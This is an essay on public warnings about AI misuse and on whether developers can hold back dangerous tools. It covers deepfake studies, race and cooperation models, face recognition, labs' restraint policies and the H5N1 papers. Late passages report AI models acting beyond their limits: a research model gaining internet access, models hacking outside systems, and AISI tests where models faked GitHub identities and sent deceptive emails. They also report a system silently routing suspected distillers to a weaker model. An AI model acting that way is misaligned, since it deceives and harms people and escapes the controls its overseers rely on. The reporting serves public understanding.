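A platform or newspaper can sometimes identify a fake and label it, so that people don't have to detect it by ear, but a labelled fake can still influence them. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) reports three experiments by the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, in which 175, 275 and 223 people watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. The warnings reduced the video's influence but did not remove it, and even participants who believed the warning often still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

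The samples were small, and participants knew almost nothing about the person except the confession, whereas in real life people may have other evidence. But the result fits older research on corrections, which found that false information keeps affecting people's judgement even after they accept that it is false.

Prebunking teaches people common manipulation tricks before they meet them. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested short videos about techniques such as emotional language and false choices. After six controlled experiments, they ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube and questioned 22,632 users, some of whom had seen one. Within a day of watching, users were about 5% better at recognising the technique.

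That is a small effect, but an advertisement is cheap and can reach millions of people. The YouTube test measured the effect with a single question, though, and did not show that anyone went on to believe or share fewer falsehoods. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with over 11,000 participants that the benefit faded as people forgot the lesson, and that reminders could restore some of it.

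Recognising a manipulative headline is also different from doubting your daughter's voice. I know of no trial that has tested whether prebunking makes people less likely to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice.

### The cost of general suspicion

A warning about deepfakes is useful only if it helps people tell fakes from real recordings, because someone who distrusts everything will catch every fake but also reject every real recording. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested this in two survey experiments for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. General warnings made participants more likely to call a political video fake, even when it was real, and did not make them better at spotting manipulated ones.

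Some of the apparent success of prebunking may have the same cause. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies of games that teach players about fake news. Players became more likely to reject news items in general, without getting better at telling true ones from false ones. The reanalysis covered only games, so it does not settle whether the YouTube videos have this fault.

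Widespread doubt can also help dishonest people. Once the public knows that recordings can be faked, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine one. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called this the liar's dividend. The excuse becomes more plausible as the public understands the technology better.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely dismissing true stories as misinformation, in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician made such a denial. When participants had read about the scandal, the denial won back some support and worked better than saying nothing or apologising. It did not work when they had seen the scandal on video.

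This suggests that when the experiments ran, between 2020 and 2022, people still trusted video enough to resist the lie. Realistic fake video has since become easy to make, so that protection may well have weakened. A developer who warns the public that it can no longer trust what it sees and hears should expect some loss of trust in true recordings too. That loss is easier to justify when the warning comes with a way to check whether a recording is real.

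### When the rules change

Rules can protect people who have never heard a warning about a technology. The fastest change on voice cloning came after thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in January 2024 from a fake President Biden urging them not to vote in the state's primary. In February the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal (Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*). The ban came less than three weeks after the calls and about a year after ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service.

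The alarm explains the timing of the ruling better than the ruling itself. The commission had begun looking into AI and robocalls the previous November, and it needed no new law because a 1991 act already restricted calls with an "artificial" voice. The ruling gave officials another tool against mass calling, but it does little to stop a criminal abroad who clones one person's voice and calls one family.

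In 2023 a group of US senators asked the consumer finance regulator to protect people from voice-cloning fraud. Loeb & Loeb's *Regulators Raise Their Voice Over the Risk of AI Voice Cloning* (2023) notes that it was unclear whether the law on unauthorised transfers covered a payment that a customer had been tricked into making. If it doesn't, the customer usually bears the loss and the bank has less reason to prevent it. Britain gave banks more reason in October 2024, when its payments regulator began requiring them to refund most victims of such fraud, up to £85,000 for domestic transfers, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The rule was a response to years of complaints about ordinary fraud, and it applies whether or not the caller used AI.

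Since 2024, the FTC has also had stronger powers against people who impersonate businesses and government agencies. It has used these powers in a dozen cases and obtained over $70 million for victims, about 2% of what Americans reported losing to imposters in 2025 alone.

### Fake nudes

Nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, show that the law can be slow to change even when most people already agree that something is wrong. An app called DeepNude made the technology notorious in June 2019. Its creator withdrew it within days, but copies and imitations spread. A potential victim who knows about these apps can do almost nothing to protect herself except keep every photograph of herself off the internet and out of other people's phones.

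The United States passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, almost six years after the release of DeepNude, an app that generated fake nude images of women. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Teenage victims and their parents had campaigned for it, and only two members of the House of Representatives voted against it. Public concern plainly mattered, but more through identifiable victims talking to legislators than through general awareness of AI.

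A scandal also prompted legislation in Europe. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in huge numbers of pictures. The EU was already amending its AI Act, mainly to simplify and delay parts of it, and legislators added a ban on nudification apps to the amendment. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. That was about eleven months after the scandal and nearly seven and a half years after DeepNude. It would probably have taken longer if an amendment had not already been under way. It is too early to know how well the ban works, especially against apps run from outside the EU.

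### Polls and the midterms

Americans do not need much more warning that AI might be dangerous. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults hold this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think development is too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

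Answering a pollster takes little effort, so these numbers are weak evidence of how people will vote. In November's midterm elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The president's party usually loses seats at midterms, so the national result is poor evidence of what voters thought about AI.

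Public concern may still have had some effect. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly, so politicians have learned that siding with the industry can be risky. Transformer wrote that strong legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. The new Congress meets in January 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT made the technology familiar.

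It is hard to rely on voters to guard against the worst dangers, because people press politicians about harms they can see, such as a higher electricity bill, and candidates choose their subjects accordingly. A model that could help someone make a virus does no visible harm until somebody uses it.

### What people can do with a warning

Awareness reduces a danger most when people can take a simple precaution that works however convincing the fake is. Family members can agree on a password, or hang up and ring the relative back on a known number. A company can require a second person to confirm any large payment through a separate channel, even one requested by the chairman. The FTC's Never Ever campaign, which ran for twelve days in June 2026, taught people what real agencies and businesses never do. A person who knows that the FTC never tells anyone to transfer money can refuse without deciding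 whether the voice is real. Nobody has yet published evidence that the campaign reduced losses, but its advice is much easier to follow than trying to detect a cloned voice by ear.

A warning can also work through institutions that control the weak point and have a reason to fix it. The switch to post-quantum cryptography is an example, since a bank can replace its encryption without its customers understanding the problem. But banks' continued use of voiceprints shows that being able to act isn't enough. Banks also need some pressure from regulators, or a share of the losses, so a developer that wants its warning heeded would do well to address the people who can apply that pressure.

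For a third group of dangers, the public can do almost nothing in time. A patient cannot check a hospital's software, and nobody can avoid an engineered virus by being sceptical. Voters can demand better hospital security or vaccine stockpiles, but laws can be slow to follow. The laws on fake nudes took years, and they came because living victims could describe what had happened to them. When a danger could kill many people the first time it occurs, a developer cannot count on the public to learn from early cases, and a warning is no substitute for restricting access to the technology while defences are built.

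## Whether one developer can hold back when rivals do not

A developer that restricts a dangerous technology usually gives something up, such as sales or a lead over its competitors, and may get little in return if a competitor then releases the same thing. Many developers conclude that holding back alone would hurt them too much, and some that they have no duty to do it. Whether they are right depends largely on how many others could release the technology and what each expects the rest to do.

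### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers can each build a tool that is too dangerous to release. Each studies the risk carefully and independently, but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one releases the tool. With twenty developers, the chance of a release rises to about 88%. In general, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is each developer's chance of making the mistake and N is the number of developers.

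When many actors can each take a step alone, the one who most overrates it is likely to take it, even if nobody is greedy or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, everyone wants what is best for the world, and people underrate the step as often as they overrate it, but only the highest estimate determines whether someone takes it. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

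GPT-2 is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Several groups copied the model in 2019 and most kept their copies private, but a single release was enough to end the restriction. The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because one person who underrates the plan can block it. Joliot's refusal in 1939 was enough to end Szilard's first attempt to keep fission research secret.

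Developers can reduce the problem by comparing their evidence before anyone acts, though this may spread the information they are worried about. A developer can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own, by demanding stronger evidence when more people are in the same position. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger for a simple case in which the step is as likely to be good as bad and a typical error in judging it is 1 unit. A lone developer should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two developers, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. In practice, a developer who learns that others have the same tool and have all kept it back should treat this as evidence that it has missed something.

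*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the curse does not affect everyone who can act alone, and developers who make this correction largely avoid it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to people citing the curse to stop others from doing things that might cause harm, and defends acting without general consent. Some valuable disclosures come from one person who disagrees with the rest. The figure of 65% also assumes that developers make their mistakes independently. Developers who read the same papers and run the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always did, the chance of a release would be only 10%.

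### A race between developers

Competitors may also take risks knowingly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

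A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

If µ = 1 and e = 1, and nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams. That level is 0.5 with two teams and 0.2 with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because a team's own carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. Each team wins half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five, while the advantage of reducing safety stays the same.

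Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about one another. If every team can see everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. A team that is 0.1 ahead of the runner-up chooses a safety level of 0.1, because if it were more careful, the runner-up would have a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake it. With two teams, the lead averages a third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. With five, the lead averages a sixth and the chance rises to 83%.

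Friendlier rivals take fewer risks. With enmity halved, two teams take full precautions if they know nothing about anyone's skill, but face a 42% chance of disaster if they know both teams' skill. Adding teams can even make the race safer if each knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

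The model assumes that one winner takes everything and that the teams cannot make agreements, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model does suggest a drawback to public tests that compare AI models. These tests help defenders judge what attackers may soon be able to do, but they also show each company how close its rivals are.

### Two kinds of game

Whether developers can trust one another's promises depends on what each would gain by breaking them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analysed this problem while working at OpenAI, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper compares the prisoner's dilemma with an easier problem, the assurance game, or stag hunt. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the difference, and higher numbers are better.

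| What you and your rival do | Your payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Your payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| You release, your rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| You hold back, your rival releases | 0 | 0 |
| Both release | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, you do better by releasing the technology, whatever your rival does. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both release and get 1 each, when you could have had 3 each if you had both held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each of you would gain by breaking yours.

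In the assurance game, you prefer to hold back if your rival does too, and you release only because you fear that your rival will. Let p be the chance that your rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p to you on average, and releasing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better for you if p is above two thirds. Believable promises can raise p above that level, and both companies then keep them because neither gains by breaking them.

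Governments and companies can also reduce how much trust is needed. If a liability law cut the payoff for releasing alone from 3 to 1, you would need to be only 40% sure that your rival would hold back. Askell and colleagues add that it helps to increase the gains from joint restraint, reduce the losses of a company that holds back alone, or convince companies that it would be worse for them than they think if everyone released. Repeated dealings also help, because companies can punish a broken promise next time. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, but not if a single release could give one company a permanent lead.

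They also recommend that companies be open about how they develop AI, because openness builds trust. This conflicts less than it seems to with the race model's warning about information, which concerns what companies know of their rivals' progress, because trust depends mostly on knowing what precautions rivals take. A company could reveal how it tests and protects its models without revealing how good the next one is, though the two kinds of information are hard to separate completely.

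OpenAI made an unusually strong promise in its 2018 charter because it worried about a race to build AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, so a rival could not safely rely on the promise.

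Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Executives often say they would slow down if everyone else did. A company in an assurance game would say this sincerely, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to say it too, because it would also like its rivals to slow down. A company's voluntary sacrifices are better evidence than its statements.

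### "If we don't, someone else will"

Holding back a dangerous tool can prevent harm even if a rival will release it later. Suppose the tool will do $10 million of harm a month once anyone releases it, and a rival is certain to release it in six months. A developer that releases it today adds $60 million of harm. If the rival might never release it, the expected addition is larger. Developers often defend a release by saying that someone else would have done it anyway, which may be a reasonable prediction but ignores the harm done in the meantime.

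Developers sometimes wrongly predict that a rival will build a dangerous technology. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that fission might make a bomb possible, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on one, so he confided in colleagues and helped to start Britain's bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues note that he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

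Even if a developer correctly predicts that rivals will go ahead, that does not settle what it ought to do. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job. A person who cares only about results would probably advise him to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do. Some AI companies have followed similar reasoning to that advice, arguing that if somebody is going to build powerful AI, it should be a careful company.

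The argument also excuses too much, because every developer can use it. If five companies can each release a dangerous tool, and each justifies doing so on the grounds that the other four will, all five will release it and each can truthfully say that its own decision made no difference. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

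Asking what rule we would want every developer to follow is a good way to choose one, but it can mislead a developer whose rivals are already breaking that rule. We might want every AI company to stop at a certain level of capability, but if only the careful ones stop, the companies that care least about safety will lead the field. A developer could instead adopt a conditional rule and hold back until a rival has actually released something equally dangerous. This would let it respond to what rivals do without using a guess about them as an excuse.

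### Face recognition

In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said that Google had built a tool that identified people by their faces and had decided not to release it, because people could use it in very bad ways. In 2013 Google also refused to approve face-recognition apps for Google Glass, its early smart glasses. In 2017 Facebook engineers strapped a phone to a baseball cap to make a prototype that spoke the names of people in view. Facebook didn't release it either, as Kashmir Hill of the New York Times later reported.

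Both companies withheld the tool but published much of the method. Facebook described its DeepFace system in a 2014 paper, and Google described FaceNet in 2015. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then released free software based on Google's paper. A small company could then build a search engine for faces if it was willing to collect the photographs.

Clearview AI, an American start-up founded in 2017, was willing to sell the police a face-search tool built on pictures it had copied without permission from Facebook and many other websites. When Hill exposed the company in January 2020, it had more than three billion pictures, and over 600 law-enforcement agencies had started using its tool in the previous year. PimEyes, founded in Poland in 2017, let anyone do a similar search. It tells customers to search only for themselves but cannot reliably stop them from searching for others.

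Google's refusal therefore gave legislators about six years to prepare, but they mostly did not use them. Illinois was better prepared than most places because a 2008 law already required companies to get people's consent before recording their facial measurements. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, sued Clearview under this law. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses and individuals across the United States, though it could still sell to police outside Illinois.

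European regulators had less effect. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, but the company has no office in the EU and disputes the regulators' authority. Since February 2025 the EU has banned building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. None of these measures has shut down PimEyes, which the two Harvard students used in 2024 for their I-XRAY glasses.

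Some large companies did follow one another's example. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition. Within days Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell theirs to American police. Amazon's ban was initially for one year. But Clearview continued to supply the police. Microsoft had already called for regulation in 2018. Askell and colleagues explain that a company may want regulation because safeguards cost money, which it may not recover if nobody is liable for misuse.

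Facebook's parent company, Meta, has changed its position on facial recognition more than once. In 2019, as part of a $5 billion settlement with the FTC, it agreed to get users' "affirmative express consent" before scanning their faces. Two years later it shut down Facebook's facial recognition tool and deleted more than a billion face templates, according to Gizmodo's *Concerns Over Meta’s Smart Glasses Have Reached the U.S. Senate* (2026).

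On 13 February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses, possibly that year. The privacy group EPIC (2026) immediately asked the FTC and state authorities to block the plan. An internal memo had recommended launching the product "during a dynamic political environment", when groups likely to object would be busy with other concerns. Three senators quoted the memo in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg and asked how passers-by could consent (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

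In June, WIRED found code for the face-recognition feature, which Meta called NameTag, in the app for Meta's smart glasses. Meta had added parts of the code as early as January but apparently hadn't switched the feature on, and said it was still only exploring the technology (Horne, 2026, in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). The software was on 50 million phones, and Meta removed it a day after the report, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. In *VICTORY*, an article for EFF, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credited the public outcry for the removal.

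Meta removed the code, but in July its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still considering face identification. He said that blind people ask for it more than anything else because they want to know who is in the room, and that veterans with brain injuries want help remembering whom they are talking to. He described digital name tags for people the wearer already knows, without a central database of faces (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). In September Meta launched glasses without a camera, amid concern about people filming women and girls without their consent (Hürriyet Daily News, *Meta launches camera-free AI glasses amid privacy pushback*).

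Other companies built what Google had refused to release, but not on the scale Google could have. Clearview sells mainly to the police, and PimEyes is a website that most people have never used. In April a group of organisations told Meta that its plans were a "far bigger threat" than the students' glasses (ACLU of Massachusetts, *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature*, 2026). If they are right, a large company can protect many people by holding back, even when smaller rivals do not.

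### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but initially did not release it. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, explained that the company had chosen to use the model for safety research and generally tried not to speed up progress in AI. Anthropic began offering Claude to the public that month, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and wrote that it was doing so now that "the gap between it and the public state of the art is smaller". The restriction had lasted less than a year. It may have delayed the race to sell chatbots by some months, but it couldn't prevent one, because OpenAI did not hold back its own chatbot.

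In April 2025 OpenAI wrote a version of the replacement argument into its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

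The last condition would stop two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other indefinitely, because neither could go below the other. But it would not stop a careless third company from pulling both down to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk is also easy for each company to meet individually. Five companies could each truthfully say they were adding only a little to the existing danger while together adding a lot.

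Anthropic had a similar clause six months before OpenAI. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was so reckless that Anthropic would add little to the risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the American government for regulation. But the policy was still based on a 2023 commitment to pause training more powerful models if Anthropic could not make them safe enough by its own standards.

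In February 2026, the third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's promise to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

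A company in an assurance game would reason this way if it did not trust the other players. The argument may well be correct, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep growing, and acting on it meant withdrawing one of the few promises that rivals might have matched. A leader that will pause only when clearly ahead may never pause in a close race, which is when the model of Armstrong and his colleagues predicts the most danger.

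Two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public without waiting for a promise from anyone. It gave up much less than it would have by pausing training, because it could still charge its chosen partners for the model and work on the next one.

### When others held back too

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about bacteria carrying toxins, genes from tumour viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. Berg had already postponed such an experiment of his own. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter rules for riskier experiments. Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere had observed the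 pause, and nobody has shown otherwise.

The pause lasted only about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment. Most of the scientists who could do them worked in universities and depended on public money, so they had little to gain by defying their colleagues and funders. Stanley Cohen, who supplied an important piece of bacterial DNA to other laboratories, asked recipients to agree not to use it for the riskiest work. Genentech, the first company to build a business on the technique, did not open until 1976. In 2008 Berg warned that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for such an agreement.

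Some restraint has spread among AI developers in 2026, even though they are rivals. OpenAI began vetting users who wanted to do hacking work in February, and Anthropic restricted Mythos more tightly in April. That month TIME reported that leading companies were increasingly limiting access to their most capable models, including GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for biology (CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026)). The companies copied one another without any formal agreement. Vetted access was easy to copy because it let them keep selling to their most valuable customers while avoiding blame for the worst misuse.

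Commercial pressure also worked against restraint. On 1 September, the day OpenAI confirmed that it would limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, Anthropic released new models with looser safeguards. Customers had complained that the earlier versions refused too many legitimate requests. Anthropic said the new safeguards would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and some users' hacking-related work about 60% less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The earlier safeguards may have been too strict, so loosening them need not mean more danger. But a company that loses customers to a less cautious rival has a reason to decide quickly that its safeguards are too strict.

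OpenAI went beyond restricting access by pausing some of its own work. After its two-week pause in August, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains such models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

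These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can risk stopping alone, but weaker evidence that it could stop for long. The second pause lasted 11 days, at a time when the leading companies were typically months apart. OpenAI also stopped to fix problems in its own laboratory that might have seriously damaged the company. A company that stopped for a year to protect outsiders would risk much more.

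### Agreements and antitrust law

Companies could wait longer if they agreed to wait together, but antitrust law makes such agreements risky because it is partly meant to stop competitors from jointly limiting what they sell. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models, a court might accept the delay as a precaution or treat the two companies as a cartel.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members should not compete on price because doing so would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The court had also held in 1940 that informal encouragement from officials did not excuse oil companies that fixed prices, so informal support from the White House may not protect developers who agree to hold back.

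The law usually lets a company decide by itself to withhold a product, and its rivals can separately do the same, as they did with vetted access. Askell and colleagues think companies can also share safety research if doing so does not reduce competition, and they point out that companies can agree on safety standards while still competing to build the better product. An agreement on how to test a model is therefore much easier to defend than an agreement not to sell one.

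Governments can remove the legal risk by making the rule themselves, and this also gives each company reason to believe the others will comply. The American nuclear industry has an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the chemical industry has a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues note that people generally consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. In 2026 the American government began to play a similar part in AI, first through voluntary commitments from six companies, and then by reportedly asking the three leading laboratories to pause their research on breaking cryptography. All three reportedly did so, though none had promised to stop alone.

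## Who decides, and who gains from restriction

Most of the AI companies, physicists and programmers who withheld something dangerous decided for themselves what to withhold. American biologists have had an outside board to advise on such decisions since 2005. That year the board reviewed a paper on the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic and supported publication, and it faced its hardest case in 2011.

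### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The natural virus rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it. The teams wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials. Both teams had US government funding. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

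The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of scientists and security specialists, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never made such a recommendation before. It reasoned that a pandemic started with such a virus could be so bad that even a small chance of one outweighed the benefits of full publication.

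The board could only advise. The journals were willing to consider cutting details from the papers if the government found a way to give the full versions to scientists who needed them. This would have been a form of vetted access, but nobody worked out who would qualify, who would check them, or how to stop them from passing the details on.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including both team leaders. They agreed that the journals should wait a while and then publish everything. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks needed to know which mutations to look for, and the group saw no practical way to share the details selectively. Some of those countries had also supplied virus samples and expected to see what scientists learned from them. But most participants worked on flu, and few on security.

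The board met again at the end of March, read revised papers and heard a classified briefing. Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die. This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both were in print by the end of June. Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, complained to officials that they had arranged the meeting to get this result, which the officials denied.

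The board was useful because it was independent of the teams and could hear secret intelligence. Its questions also made Fouchier explain his results better, and the dispute led the researchers to stop such experiments for a year. But the board saw the papers only after the teams had finished the work and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. It recommended a kind of restriction that nobody knew how to carry out. It reversed its advice after about three months, partly because the facts had become clearer and partly because the restriction had proved unworkable.

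The Dutch government had a stronger power, export control. It told Fouchier he needed a licence to send his paper abroad, because European rules controlled technology that could help someone make biological weapons. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement the next year, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 without settling whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper.

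The American government moved its own checks to an earlier stage. In March 2012 it told agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins. In October 2014 it stopped funding experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a new rule required officials to review such experiments before funding them. These rules depended mainly on public funding, so privately funded laboratories, which include most leading AI laboratories, could largely ignore them.

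### Objections to letting developers decide

A developer that restricts a tool also chooses whom to protect. Anthropic picked the first users of Claude Mythos, mostly large technology companies, and small hospitals had no say. Security teams and biologists can apply to use its later models of this kind, but Anthropic still judges the applications. By default, it also keeps these users' data for 30 days to monitor them for misuse.

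A developer may also restrict whatever threatens its business and call this safety. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, on 9 June 2026, the model passed risky requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified users of the switch. But if the system flagged someone for possibly distilling Fable 5 to train a rival model, it switched without notifying them. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that AI researchers accused the company of misleading its users and hampering open-source research. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June.

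Distillation can spread dangerous abilities, so Anthropic had both a safety and a commercial reason to prevent it. It had no obvious safety reason to mislead an honest researcher about which model was answering. The company corrected this within two days, but only because outsiders found out and complained.

Developers also keep using the technology they withhold, which gives them an advantage for as long as the restriction lasts. A company's own engineers can work with a new model for months while customers and competitors use the previous one. For example, the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 were found using models that nobody outside the two companies could buy.

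AI models can be dangerous even when developers only use them internally. An unreleased model took part in OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that many earlier proposals for governing AI had overlooked internal use. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, outsiders who might have acted could not see a danger that staff had recognized but were unable to address.

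### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, critics suspected it of seeking publicity. In spring 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar charge against Anthropic, calling the restricted release of Mythos "fear-based marketing". TechCrunch reported the remark, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes machine-written news. Within weeks OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in much the same way.

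The charge of marketing is plausible because a company that says its model can break into any major operating system is also telling investors that it leads the field. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares that year. Basu relates that its leaked prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the warning is poor evidence of marketing, since companies can be sued for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus.

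Better evidence comes from people who checked the claims. The security company Aisle's results with smaller models and Mythos's false alarms about curl suggest that the announcement exaggerated the model's lead in finding flaws. But AISI, which had nothing to sell, confirmed that Mythos was much better than earlier models at carrying out a simulated attack.

AISI also found a danger that developers would not choose to advertise. In July it counted 19 unauthorised actions that models had taken against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, and it said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours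 and were not separate incidents.

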